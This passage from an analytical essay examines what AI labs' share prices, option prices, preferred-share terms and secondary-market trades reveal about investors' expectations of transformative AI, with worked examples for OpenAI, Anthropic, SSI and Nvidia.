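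Governments might also intervene. During the Second World War, Britain taxed companies' excess profits at 100%, and the United States taxed them at up to 95%. A government would have similar reasons to tax an AI company heavily or take it over if its technology put millions of people out of work or gave it military power. An investor who expects the most extreme outcomes to provoke that response should expect those outcomes to pay less than moderate success would.

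OpenAI once capped its investors' returns. The first investors in the for-profit arm it created in 2019 could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the non-profit that controlled it. In its agreement with investors, OpenAI advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play once AI could do most human work. Under the cap, someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, whether OpenAI ended up worth $5 trillion or $50 trillion.

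OpenAI dropped the caps in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the shares and a warrant, which gives it the right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time, so the warrant would apply if the company were worth more than roughly $5 trillion in 2040. If transformative AI came late and made OpenAI worth $20 trillion, other shareholders would have to give up part of the gain but would still do far better than under a fixed cap. A price from 2026 therefore reflects very large outcomes more fully than one from 2023 did.

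Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has not capped returns. In 2023 it set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company, and gave the trust the power to choose most of the directors over time. A board chosen that way might hold back a dangerous but profitable model. Shareholders would then lose money in the circumstances that a buyer betting on transformative AI is paying for.

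Extinction would wipe out government bonds along with shares, so the risk of it matters more to the argument from interest rates than to the choice between shares.

### Buying AI shares as insurance

All of these failures make a lab's price understate the chance of transformative AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) describes a bias in the opposite direction. People who fear that AI will take their income may buy AI shares as insurance and pay more than the expected profits justify, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim.

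Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, models a typical household that owns shares and also earns wages. Every year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. When it happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes a quarter less. The dividends of listed AI companies grow from 15% of the economy to 32%. Because the economy also grows, those dividends multiply by 3.2, while other companies' dividends multiply by only 1.2.

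The model assumes fairly strong risk aversion, so after losing a quarter of its consumption the household values an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much. AI shares therefore pay about three times as much just when each dollar matters about three times as much. The household bids up their price in advance:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares, price ÷ dividend | Other shares, price ÷ dividend | Ratio |
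|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1%, and one in five singularities causes extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Ignoring the insurance motive would lead an observer to infer too high a probability. With these numbers, the household pays for a 1% chance as if it were about 3%. Likewise, if OpenAI's whole $1.25 trillion price seemed to imply a 1% yearly chance of a $20 trillion prize, but its buyers had the same motive, their actual estimate would be closer to 0.3%.

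AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline. Chen says in the preface that one result, about when the public would want to stop AI development, is wrong as written. The model's share prices don't depend on that result, but they do depend heavily on the assumed numbers. The prices are also far too low. The S&P 500 trades at about 94 times its dividends, while no share in the model trades above 27 times, so only the ratio between the two kinds of share is worth comparing with the real world. Chen points to the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, which has risen roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that faster earnings growth explains part of the gap. The paper offers no direct evidence that anyone buys AI shares as insurance.

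The motive is also probably weaker in the private rounds. In Chen's model, ordinary households can't buy founders' stakes or shares in private companies, so they concentrate their buying on listed AI companies. The funds that bought OpenAI shares in November have less reason to worry about losing wages, though the people whose savings they manage might worry about that. The effect should be larger for Nvidia, and for Anthropic now that anyone can buy its shares.

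People who expect labs to lose their profits to competitors or a government have little reason to hold lab shares as insurance against losing their jobs. Even a tax that left the labs' profits alone could lower their share prices. In Chen's model, AI shares become cheaper when the government taxes the owners of AI after a singularity and gives the money to households, because households then need less insurance.

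### What option prices can add

A share price reflects only the average of the outcomes investors expect, but option prices also give some information about how widely those outcomes vary. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on or before a set date. It is worth exercising only if the share price ends up above the strike, so calls with a very high strike are bets on very good outcomes.

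Suppose someone could buy the right to purchase all of OpenAI for $5 trillion. If the company is certain to be worth about $1.25 trillion, the right is worthless. If it instead has a 5% chance of being worth $15 trillion, as in the first table, the right is worth about $500 billion, which is 5% of a $10 trillion gain. These two beliefs give the same share price but very different option prices.

Nvidia's options show how this works in practice. After the company split its shares in June 2024, they traded at about $124. At that price, a call with a strike of $275 that expired on 18 December 2026 cost $15.00, and one with a strike of $280 cost $14.50. Someone who bought the $275 call and sold the $280 call would pay a net 50 cents. They would get nothing if Nvidia ended below $275, $5 if it ended above $280, and something in between otherwise. Paying 50 cents for a possible $5 makes sense if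 the chance of winning is about 10%:

$$P(\text{price above about } \$280) \approx \frac{15.00 - 14.50}{280 - 275} = 10\%$$

Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed in 1978 that repeating this calculation for every strike gives the full range of outcomes the options imply. The estimate for any one pair is rough because these options rarely traded. If the gap had been 25 or 75 cents instead of 50, the result would have been 5% or 15%. Allowing for the interest the 50 cents could have earned in the meantime raises the 10% estimate to about 11%.

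The larger difficulty is that the 10% includes a price for risk. Shares like Nvidia's tend to do well when investors are already doing well and value extra money less, so investors hold them only if they expect to earn more than safe bonds pay. Suppose Nvidia's price swings by about 50% a year and its holders expect a return of 12% when safe bonds pay 4%. Under the standard option-pricing formula, an option-implied chance of 10% then means investors actually put the chance at about 15%. But if Chen is right that investors buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income, their actual estimate is below 10%. To decide which applies, an analyst would need to know whether Nvidia's holders expect to be better or worse off when AI succeeds.

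Nvidia is now very unlikely to reach the range. Its shares closed at $154.57 in the last session before 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Ends at $154.57* (2026). On 4 December they fell to $136.81 during trading and closed down 7.8%. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) attributes the fall to reports that Nvidia would file its quarterly accounts late and that OpenAI had missed its sales target. The share price would have to double within two weeks for the $275 call to pay.

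The 10% estimate could still have been right, since something with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. But the outcome shows how loosely share prices follow the technology. AI models improved greatly over those two years, yet Nvidia's price on 4 December was only about a tenth above $124. Someone who foresaw that progress could still have lost all the money they put into those calls.

Anthropic's listing has made the same test possible for a leading lab. *US venues to roll out Anthropic options* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that US exchanges began trading options on its shares on 23 November, a week after its Nasdaq debut. An analyst could use two calls with strikes near three times the current share price to estimate the implied chance that Anthropic will be worth about $4.5 trillion. Calls that far from the current price usually trade very little, so the analyst would need to treat their quotes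 with caution. OpenAI doesn't plan to list until 2027.

Even good quotes would give little information about timelines, because stock options on US exchanges usually expire within about three years. Options from late 2026 could show whether investors see a chance of Anthropic's share price tripling by 2029. Their prices would not reflect an investor's belief in transformative AI in 2040 unless something happened before the options expired to make that belief move the share price. A share can also triple for ordinary reasons, such as a coding product that sells better than expected.

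### Labs with nothing to sell

The ordinary business is the hardest part of the mixture to separate out, so labs with no business yet are the most direct bets on capability. The best known is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported in July that SSI had no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a product might be close.

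SSI raised $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion in September 2024, and its $32 billion valuation dates from 2025. In July 2026 Nvidia bought a stake that the two companies called "substantial", without disclosing the terms. SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, notes that LinkedIn listed 33 people as working at SSI and cites press reports that Nvidia invested $5 billion. The $32 billion valuation may therefore be out of date.

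Investors are still funding companies at this stage. In early December 2026, Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, a new company that aims to speed up science with AI, according to a Financial Times report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. The report gave no valuation.

If SSI's ordinary business is worth nothing, its price is the probability of success times the present value of success. At a 15% discount rate, a price of $32 billion implies about a 0.3% chance of success worth $20 trillion if it comes in five years, 0.65% if it comes in ten, and 2.6% if it comes in twenty. If success in ten years would make SSI worth only $1 trillion, which is less than OpenAI is worth now, the chance is 13%. Even with no ordinary business to value, the implied probability varies about fortyfold across these assumptions about the size and date of success.

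SSI's ordinary value may not be zero, either. Big technology companies pay billions for small groups of well-known researchers, and Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025. Investors might reasonably expect to get much of their money back that way even if the research failed. Nvidia's investment is also harder to interpret than a fund's. Nvidia says it agreed to the deal after close contact with SSI's secret research, so it knew more than most buyers, but it also sells the chips that SSI will use.

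A share in SSI also pays only if SSI itself succeeds. A 0.65% chance of a $20 trillion prize in ten years could therefore mean a 50% chance of transformative AI by then and, if it arrives, about a 1 in 77 chance that SSI is the company that profits, or a 5% chance of transformative AI and about a 1 in 8 chance that SSI profits.

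## How preferred shares and suppliers' stakes raise headline valuations

A headline valuation applies the price of the newest preferred shares to every share, so it can exceed what the buyers think the company is worth. The size of the gap depends on what protections the buyers get and whether they also profit from selling chips or computing to the lab.

### What a preferred share pays

The basic protection is the liquidation preference, the right to get back a set sum, usually what the investor paid, before other owners are paid if the company is sold or closes down. If the company does well, the investor converts the preferred shares into common shares and takes a proportionate part of the proceeds instead.

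Suppose investors pay $10 billion for 10% of a company, with the right to get their money back first. The headline valuation is $100 billion. The company will later sell for either $100 billion or $10 billion, with equal odds. If it sells for $100 billion, the investors' 10% is worth $10 billion. If it sells for $10 billion, their 10% would be worth only $1 billion, so they use their right to be repaid first and take the whole $10 billion. They get $10 billion either way, so $10 billion is a fair price, ignoring interest. But the company's expected value is only $55 billion. The founders and staff, who own the other 90%, get either $90 billion or nothing, so each of their shares is worth half what the investors paid per share.

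Changing the odds doesn't change the headline:

| Chance that the company sells for $100bn | Headline | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100bn | $91bn |
| 50% | $100bn | $55bn |
| 10% | $100bn | $19bn |

A buyer with this much protection pays the same price whether or not success is likely, so the headline valuation reflects what the company would be worth if it succeeded and doesn't measure how likely success is.

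More generally, if investors always get their money back in a sale below the headline, the company's expected value *V* and the headline *P* are related by

$$\frac{V}{P} = 1 - s\,(1-x)$$

where *s* is the chance of such a sale and *x* is the average sale price as a fraction of the headline. In the example *s* is 0.5 and *x* is 0.1, which gives 0.55.

A stock-market listing usually removes the protection. Most preferred shares convert automatically into common shares when the company lists, provided the listing is large enough, even if the holder loses money as a result. If the $10 billion outcome were a listing instead of a sale, the investors' 10% stake would be worth $1 billion. Knowing that in advance, they would pay only $5.5 billion for the stake, and the headline valuation would be $55 billion, equal to the expected value.

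Some investors negotiate a way around this. They may get a veto over low-priced listings, or a guaranteed return, under which the company gives them extra shares if the listing price is too low to provide that return. They may also get seniority, which means they are repaid before earlier investors when there isn't enough for everyone.

In October 2014, the payments company Square sold shares at $15.46 each and reported a valuation of $6 billion. The buyers got both seniority and a guarantee. Each share would bring its owner at least $15.46 if the company was sold, or at least $18.56 worth of common shares if it listed. Square listed in November 2015 at $9 a share and had to give these investors extra shares worth $93 million.

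### How large the gap was at other private companies

Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, measured the effect of such terms at 135 American "unicorns", private companies with headline valuations above $1 billion. The headline valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and 14 were more than double fair value. A company whose headline valuation is 48% too high is worth about a third less than that valuation.

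Gornall and Strebulaev describe their method in a 2017 working paper, an earlier version of the study that put the average overvaluation at 50%. Three lawyers and three law students extracted the rights of each class of share from the companies' charters. The model assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price for their own shares, that a company's value has a volatility of about 90% a year, and that the company goes public, is sold or closes after four years on average. It uses option pricing to find the company value at which the newest shares would be worth exactly what the investors paid, then uses that value to price every other class.

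"Fair value" in this work therefore means the value consistent with what the newest investors paid, after adjusting for the contract terms. If those investors were too optimistic, the fair value is too high.

The working paper shows what each term does by starting from a company that raised $50 million at a $450 million valuation and now raises $100 million at a $1 billion headline valuation on plain terms. The table gives the effect of changing one term at a time and how often the newest investors in the sample had that term.

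| What the newest investors get | Headline above fair value | Share of the 135 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Money back once, ranking equally with earlier investors | 30% | Starting case |
| Money back before all other investors | 36% | 32% |
| Money back twice | 94% | 6% (any multiple above one) |
| Money back, then also a share of what is left | 53% | 13% |
| No forced conversion at a listing below the headline | 55% | 24% |
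| Money back guaranteed at a listing | 56% | 14% (any guarantee) |

Guarantees and vetoes that apply at a listing raise headline valuations far more than seniority does, because big start-ups that succeed tend to list, and a plain preference disappears when they do. Part of the 30% gap in the starting case comes from counting shares that the company has set aside for future staff options but hasn't issued, rather than from protections. Without those shares, the gap is 23%.

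The gap is larger in small rounds. At the same headline valuation, it would be 44% if the same company raised only $10 million and 14% if it raised $400 million. When investors buy a large part of a company, many of the shares counted in the headline valuation carry the protections.

The 48% average gives a small company as much weight as a large one. In the working paper, the average headline was $3.3 billion and the average fair value was $2.6 billion, a gap of about 27%, so the more valuable companies had smaller gaps. This is one reason to be cautious about applying the 48% to a lab worth a trillion dollars. The 48% is the gap for the whole company, although Kurz and colleagues describe it as the gap between the headline and the value of common shares. The working paper found a gap of 58% for common shares alone.

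Share terms can also make a company's headline valuation rise while its fair value falls. In August 2008, after several failed launches and during the financial crisis, SpaceX raised money at a headline valuation 36% higher than in its previous round, having promised the new investors twice their money back. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value had fallen by 67%. Anyone who read the headline valuation as a forecast would have thought investors had become more optimistic about SpaceX, when they had become much less optimistic.

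### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

*Anthropic stock*, a page on the private-share marketplace Forge, lists the same simple terms for each Anthropic funding round from 2023 to May 2026. Investors get their money back once, and those who take it don't also share in the rest. All rounds rank equally, and each preferred share converts into one common share. These terms match the starting case in the table, where the gap is 30%.

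Even 30% is too high for Anthropic, because the model's assumptions about exits suit much smaller companies. It assumes that any company worth more than $100 billion at exit will have listed and its preferred shares will have converted to common. This hardly matters for a $3 billion start-up, whose investors would all be happy to convert at $100 billion anyway. But Anthropic, at $965 billion, would have to lose about 90% of its value before the preference paid anything.

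Takeovers of companies that size are indeed almost unknown. The biggest that Gornall and Strebulaev mention, Vodafone's purchase of Mannesmann in 1999, cost $172 billion, less than a fifth of Anthropic's May headline. A sale at that price would still have repaid Anthropic's investors, who had put in $118 billion by Forge's count, as long as lenders and suppliers with prior claims left enough. So the protection was real, but only in an unlikely disaster. If a failed lab would fetch a fifth of its headline, the formula above gives these values:

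| Chance of such a sale | Value as a share of the headline | Anthropic at $965bn | OpenAI at $1.25tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | $926bn | $1.20tn |
| 10% | 92% | $888bn | $1.15tn |
| 25% | 80% | $772bn | $1.00tn |

The top rows seem to fit Anthropic. It announced the round on 28 May 2026, and Peterson notes that four days later it announced it had filed confidentially for a listing. Buyers in that round must have thought a listing was close. Anthropic listed in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and the preference never paid anything.

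The listing also ended the economic differences between share classes. According to Anthropic's listing prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Class A shares sold to the public and the Class N shares held mainly by business partners are identical except in voting and conversion. The special classes that give control to the founders, staff and the company's trust carry no claim on profits. One market price can therefore value the whole company, which the price in a funding round could not.

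Before a company lists, the nearest thing to a price for its common shares is an appraisal. American tax rules push private companies to get one before they grant staff options, so, as Kurz and colleagues point out, the same company has two valuations on the same date. At Square, many of the options granted around the 2014 round let staff buy shares at $9.11, when investors were paying $15.46. Square listed a year later at $9, much closer to the appraisal than to the price behind the headline valuation.

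Companies want low appraisals of their common shares because staff then pay less for them, and Gornall and Strebulaev warn that accuracy is a low priority in these appraisals. For companies that had raised three main rounds, one appraisal provider's figures put the typical price of preferred shares 186% above the value of common shares. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated a median gap of about 40% for unicorns. As a listing approaches, appraisers give more weight to the case in which all preferred shares convert to common, and the two prices converge.

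The $65 billion that Anthropic said it had raised in May included shares bought far below the $589.01 price behind its $965 billion headline valuation. By Forge's count, investors paid $589.01 for only 101 million shares, or $59.5 billion in all. Another 163 million shares went for $20.93 or $50.48 each, or $5.5 billion in all. Forge gives no reason for the low prices, but Amazon also paid $50.48 in November 2024, so these were probably older loans converting into shares on terms agreed long before. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, attributes most of Anthropic's loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 to such loans (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), because the shares promised to the lenders had become so valuable. The investors who converted at $20.93 were not agreeing that a share was worth $589.

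Much less is public about OpenAI. SoftBank disclosed that it was buying preferred shares, but Peterson notes that the announcement describes only SoftBank's investment, not the full share structure. Gornall and Strebulaev's method requires knowing the rights of every share class, so an outsider cannot apply it to OpenAI.

A plain preference also matters more at OpenAI, which is burning cash and doesn't plan to list until 2027. If the listing slipped and sales kept missing their targets, a rescue sale to a larger technology company would become more plausible, and new investors would pay more for protection against it. OpenAI could then do what SpaceX did and keep its headline valuation up by offering better terms. A valuation that holds steady through bad news is weaker evidence of investors' confidence if the terms have improved than if they haven't changed.

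### Money promised in stages

A headline valuation includes all the new money, even money that investors haven't yet paid. Without the $35 billion that Amazon made conditional on a listing or a technological milestone, OpenAI's March 2026 valuation would have been $817 billion, or 4% lower.

Delayed payment also makes shares cheaper than they look. When OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, SoftBank and its partners were to pay $10 billion in April and the other $30 billion in December, and the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. To an investor who wants a 15% yearly return, a dollar due in eight months costs about 91 cents today, so the whole investment cost about $37 billion in April's money. For the same number of shares, that is about 7% below the announced price. The right to pay less if the restructuring failed was also worth something.

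Anthropic's biggest backers have similar arrangements. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes contracts under which Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, while Amazon's money depends on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes. The targets are blacked out in the filed copies. Google also has an option to buy $10 billion of shares, according to *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026). An option lets an investor see how the company does before deciding whether to buy more shares, so the investor may accept a higher price on the shares it buys now.

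The conditions also show what these investors wanted to know before paying more. Google and Amazon tied further investment to revenue and computing capacity, which an ordinary software boom could deliver. Of these conditions, only Amazon's technological milestone at OpenAI concerns what AI can do.

### Investors who also sell to the lab

A supplier that buys a lab's shares can also earn money from selling to it. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, the lab spends the money on that company's chips, and half of each dollar of sales is profit. The chip maker earns $5 billion from the sales whatever happens to the lab, so it breaks even if its shares are worth only $5 billion. It could therefore agree to a headline valuation twice as high as its own estimate of the lab's value.

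That works only if the investment brings sales that the chip maker wouldn't otherwise have made. A company that can sell every chip it produces gains nothing by selling to the lab rather than to another customer, so the shares alone have to be worth the price. AI chips were scarce for much of 2026, which limits how much suppliers would have overpaid.

The sales are large compared with the investments. Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, or about six dollars for each dollar invested. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports further commitments of at least $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes these sums even if it doesn't use the capacity, but it pays only as the companies deliver it. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to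 spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a larger total for all suppliers, and Mowshowitz puts that total at roughly $800 billion in commitments.

The chipmaker Broadcom goes further and lends Anthropic some of its rent. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, puts Anthropic's leases with Broadcom at $161.2 billion. Under a separate agreement, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes (promises to pay later) in place of cash rent. The notes carry 9% annual interest, rising to 13% if Anthropic breaches certain terms, and the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid. This lets Anthropic report growth it hasn't yet had to pay for, and ties Broadcom's sales to Anthropic's survival.

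Chip makers and cloud companies bought in again at the listing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) relays a report that Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft and others agreed to buy $26 billion of Class N shares. They agreed to pay the same price as the public, so their purchase added demand without setting a separate price.

A higher price also lets a supplier that already owns shares report a gain on them. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, it raised the value of its Anthropic preferred shares by about $50.5 billion to reflect the price in the latest funding round, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Forge lists Amazon among the investors in that round. Such a company can invest a modest sum at a high price and report a much larger gain on the shares it already holds.

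There is no evidence that Amazon overpaid for Anthropic's shares to gain business as a supplier, and doing so would have been difficult. Anthropic reported that four investment firms, Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia, led the May round. They had no chips or computing to sell, and they paid the same $589.01 a share as Amazon. When such investors supply most of the money, a supplier's side benefits can't explain the price. The objection applies more to OpenAI's March round, because Amazon, which rents computing to OpenAI, promised $50 billion of the $122 billion.

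The best defence of supplier-investors is that they know more than anyone else outside the lab. EconoTimes reports that cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so the cloud companies could see demand for Claude grow or stall before any fund saw the figures. They also had reason to be careful, since Amazon, for example, would lose both its shares and a $110 billion customer if Anthropic failed. An investor with that much already at stake should want a lower price.

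People can know a lab's sales well and still disagree widely about its value. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' own filings and found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. Public disclosures are also incomplete. Both sides named each other in only four of eighteen relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts. Akamai, which runs computing networks, disclosed a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't attribute it to Akamai by name.

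### How much to take off the headline

Nearly all of these corrections lower the valuation. For a lab with plain terms that expects to list soon, the preference is worth perhaps 4–8% of the headline valuation, and conditional or delayed money a few per cent more. Taking about 10% off Anthropic's May valuation seems reasonable, which leaves roughly $870 billion. The range for OpenAI is wider because its terms aren't public. If they inflate its headline valuation as much as the average unicorn's terms do, its $1.25 trillion would fall to about $845 billion. But the right correction is probably much closer to 10%, given OpenAI's size and its plan to list within about a year. The effect of suppliers' side benefits is harder to estimate, but is probably small wherever independent funds paid the same price.

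A correction of this size matters to the argument about revenue, because the revenue needed to justify a price falls roughly in proportion to the price. It matters much less to timelines. Suppose again that OpenAI's whole price is a bet on a $20 trillion prize in ten years, discounted at 15%. The $1.25 trillion headline valuation implies a 25% chance of success. Cutting the valuation by 10% lowers that chance to 23%, and cutting it by a third lowers it to 17%. If the chance stays at 25%, the prize instead arrives later, by nine months in the first case and just under three years in the second. Both delays are much shorter than the fifteen-year range of arrival dates already compatible with the headline price.

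The value of these terms is also poor evidence of when investors expect transformative AI. If a lab builds transformative AI and its shareholders collect, every preferred share converts and earns the same as a common share. A liquidation preference pays only when the company disappoints, so its value depends on how much investors fear failure. Two investors who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive could value the preference equally.

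## Prices at which existing private shares change hands

Staff and early investors sometimes sell their shares in a lab between funding rounds, on what is called the secondary market. The lab raises no money from these sales. Their prices are more recent than the last round's and could in principle correct it. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that secondary prices in July 2026 implied Anthropic was worth $1.2 trillion, compared with $965 billion in its May round.

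### What each kind of sale measures

Some staff sell their shares in tender offers, where the lab picks the buyers, agrees a price with them and lets staff sell up to a limit. *Q2 2026 US VC Secondary Market Watch* (Zheng and Wilkins, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff sold $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025, and Anthropic's sold $5.5 billion in February 2026. As in a funding round, the price reflects what a few large funds will pay, but it can still provide new information. OpenAI's October sale valued the company at $500 billion, up from $300 billion in its March round.

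Other holders sell through marketplaces such as Forge and Hiive, or through brokers, who match one seller with one buyer. Data firms such as Caplight collect these trades and quotes, and multiply the price per share by the company's total number of shares to get an implied valuation. There are few buyers, and they are rich. In September 2026, an investor told Garfinkle that it was hard to buy Anthropic shares with less than $25 million, while $500,000 to $1 million was enough for OpenAI (Garfinkle, 2026, *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million*).

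Smaller buyers often use a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists to hold one lab's shares for many investors. Only the vehicle that owns the shares needs the lab's approval, so people can trade stakes in it, or layer a second vehicle on top of it, without asking the lab. Each layer charges fees. *Inside the fraud-ripe feeding frenzy to snag Anthropic shares* (Garfinkle, 2026) cites a market insider who described vehicles with more than four layers, where the fees came to 20% at the start, 2% a year, and more than 30% of any profit.

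A buyer who puts $100 into such a vehicle for five years pays $30 in fixed fees. If the fees come out at the start, only $70 buys shares, and the shares must rise 43% before the buyer breaks even. A buyer who thinks the price is $1 trillion is therefore in effect paying $1.43 trillion. If the shares double, the buyer gets back about $128.

Anyone with a brokerage account can buy listed funds that own private shares. Most are closed-end funds, which have a fixed number of shares and don't buy them back on demand, so a fund's price depends on demand for its own shares and can drift far from the value of what it owns.

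Buyers of tokens and futures may have no claim on any share. In mid-2025 the trading app Robinhood gave European customers tokens tied to OpenAI, and OpenAI responded that the tokens were not equity and that it had not approved any transfer. Futures pay out according to a share price, so traders can bet on a fall or a rise. On 10 November 2026 a contract on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid implied a price of $98 for Anthropic's shares, or about $1.7 trillion for the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Pre-IPO Contract Implies $98 Share Price Above Offer Range* (2026). That was well above the $70–78 range in Anthropic's prospectus and within about a dollar of the first day's close. The contract had an advantage over the other channels because traders knew that a public price was days away.

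### Why the quoted prices mislead

Very few shares change hands. Caplight's chief executive told Garfinkle that the firm saw about $1.5 billion of interest in Anthropic's shares between April and early September, which is roughly 0.1% of the company at September's price. Quartz (2026) reported in July that completed trades were uncommon even as the implied valuation reached $1.2 trillion.

Nobody knows the size of the whole market either. Zheng and Wilkins estimate that $90–124 billion of American start-up shares changed hands in the year to June 2026. They could trace only about $30 billion of that to platforms, brokers and tender offers. The rest of the estimate comes from a model that assumes, for example, that 30% of stakes more than ten years old are for sale.

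Press reports often mix asking prices and bids with prices buyers paid. In April 2026 one holder wanted to sell Anthropic shares at a valuation of $1.15 trillion and a large fund offered $1.05 trillion, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic*. Neither figure was the price of a completed trade, and the gap between them was more than a quarter of Anthropic's latest official valuation. Brokers also offer the same block of shares more than once, and a buyer who contacts five brokers can look like five buyers.

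The lab can also refuse a transfer, or use a right of first refusal, which lets it buy the shares itself at the price the outsider agreed to pay. It has the most reason to buy when the price is low, so the trades that outsiders complete will tend to be at higher prices. Companies on Forge have used this right at an average rate of 17.7% since 2019, according to data that Zheng and Wilkins reproduce.

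Staff usually sell common shares, which lack the protections of the preferred shares sold in funding rounds, so a 10% discount to the last round's price may reflect only that difference.

OpenAI (2025) warned in July 2025 that any transfer without its written consent is void, so some buyers may own nothing. It listed special purpose vehicles (SPVs), tokens and forward contracts (promises to hand over shares later) among the offers it does not endorse. Anthropic (2026) goes further and bars SPVs from holding its shares. In May 2026 it named eight firms as unauthorised, including Forge and Hiive, which both told Axios (*Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales*, 2026) that they handle only approved transfers. By mid-July Anthropic had removed seven of the eight from the list.

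Axios expected little enforcement, because a legal fight over small holders could have delayed Anthropic's listing. Still, the risk of ending up with nothing should lower what buyers pay, and that discount would be unrelated to the lab's prospects.

### Why optimists set the price

In 1977 the economist Edward Miller argued that shares tend to be overpriced when nobody can sell them short. Pessimists stay away, as they do from a lab's funding round, and the price settles at the valuation of the least optimistic buyer needed to take up all the shares. That price can be far above the average investor's valuation.

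Suppose investors' valuations of a lab are spread evenly between $0.5 trillion and $1.5 trillion, and every buyer buys the same amount. If there are enough shares for a tenth of the investors, the price is $1.4 trillion, because a tenth of them think the lab is worth at least that.

| Investors' valuations | Average | Enough shares for | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5tn to $1.5tn | $1tn | half of the investors | $1tn |
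| $0.5tn to $1.5tn | $1tn | one in ten | $1.4tn |
| $0.5tn to $1.5tn | $1tn | one in fifty | $1.48tn |
| $0 to $2tn | $1tn | one in ten | $1.8tn |

The average opinion is the same in every row. The price rises when fewer holders sell, and rises more when investors disagree more. Both conditions apply to the labs. Brokers said almost nobody was willing to sell Anthropic shares in July, and few questions divide investors as much as whether transformative AI is close. A lab's share price could therefore rise because investors became less certain about timelines, even if their average forecast stayed the same.

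Buyers who know that pessimists are missing from the market should bid less to allow for the views they don't see, so prices need not be too high on average. Professional funds probably do some of this. Doukas describes an opposing hypothesis, in which more disagreement makes a share cheaper, but it depends on investors being able to sell short freely, which nobody can do with a private lab's shares. Miller's argument seems to fit this market better, though it doesn't give the size of the effect.

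### A fund at 31 times its assets

The Fundrise Innovation Fund owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and other technology companies. It listed in New York on 19 March 2026 with assets of about $19 a share. Six days later its share price reached $575, over 31 times its assets per share, according to Ji in *The hot Fundrise VCX fund falls 45% as IPO mania subsides*.

Some premium made sense because the fund's published asset value lags behind the market until its companies raise money again. At the time, Anthropic's last round valued it at $380 billion, and within a month brokers were quoting about $1 trillion. But even if every company in the fund had been worth three times its stated value, the assets would have come to about $57 a share, a tenth of the peak price. At 31 times its $380 billion valuation, Anthropic would be worth about $12 trillion, more than a third of annual US output.

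On 26 March the short seller Citron Research revealed that it was betting against the fund, and the share price fell 31% to $262, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fund With Stakes in Anthropic, SpaceX Plunges After Short Report* (2026). That was still about 14 times the value of the fund's assets per share. People who invested before the listing couldn't sell until August, as one of them wrote on Financial Samurai, a blog that Fundrise sponsors. Few shares were therefore available to buy or borrow. Miller's argument predicts a very high price while supply is tight and a sharp fall once a sceptic can act, as happened here.

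In September the fund announced that it could sell up to $1 billion of new shares at a premium, which suggests that its shares still traded above the value of its assets. When such a premium shrinks, investors can lose money even if the assets gain value. An earlier fund, Destiny Tech100, traded as high as $105 a share after its launch in March 2024, when it held under $5 of assets per share. By March 2026 its assets had roughly quadrupled to $19.97 a share, but its price had fallen to $29.35, so someone who bought at the peak had lost 72%.

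### What staff sales reveal

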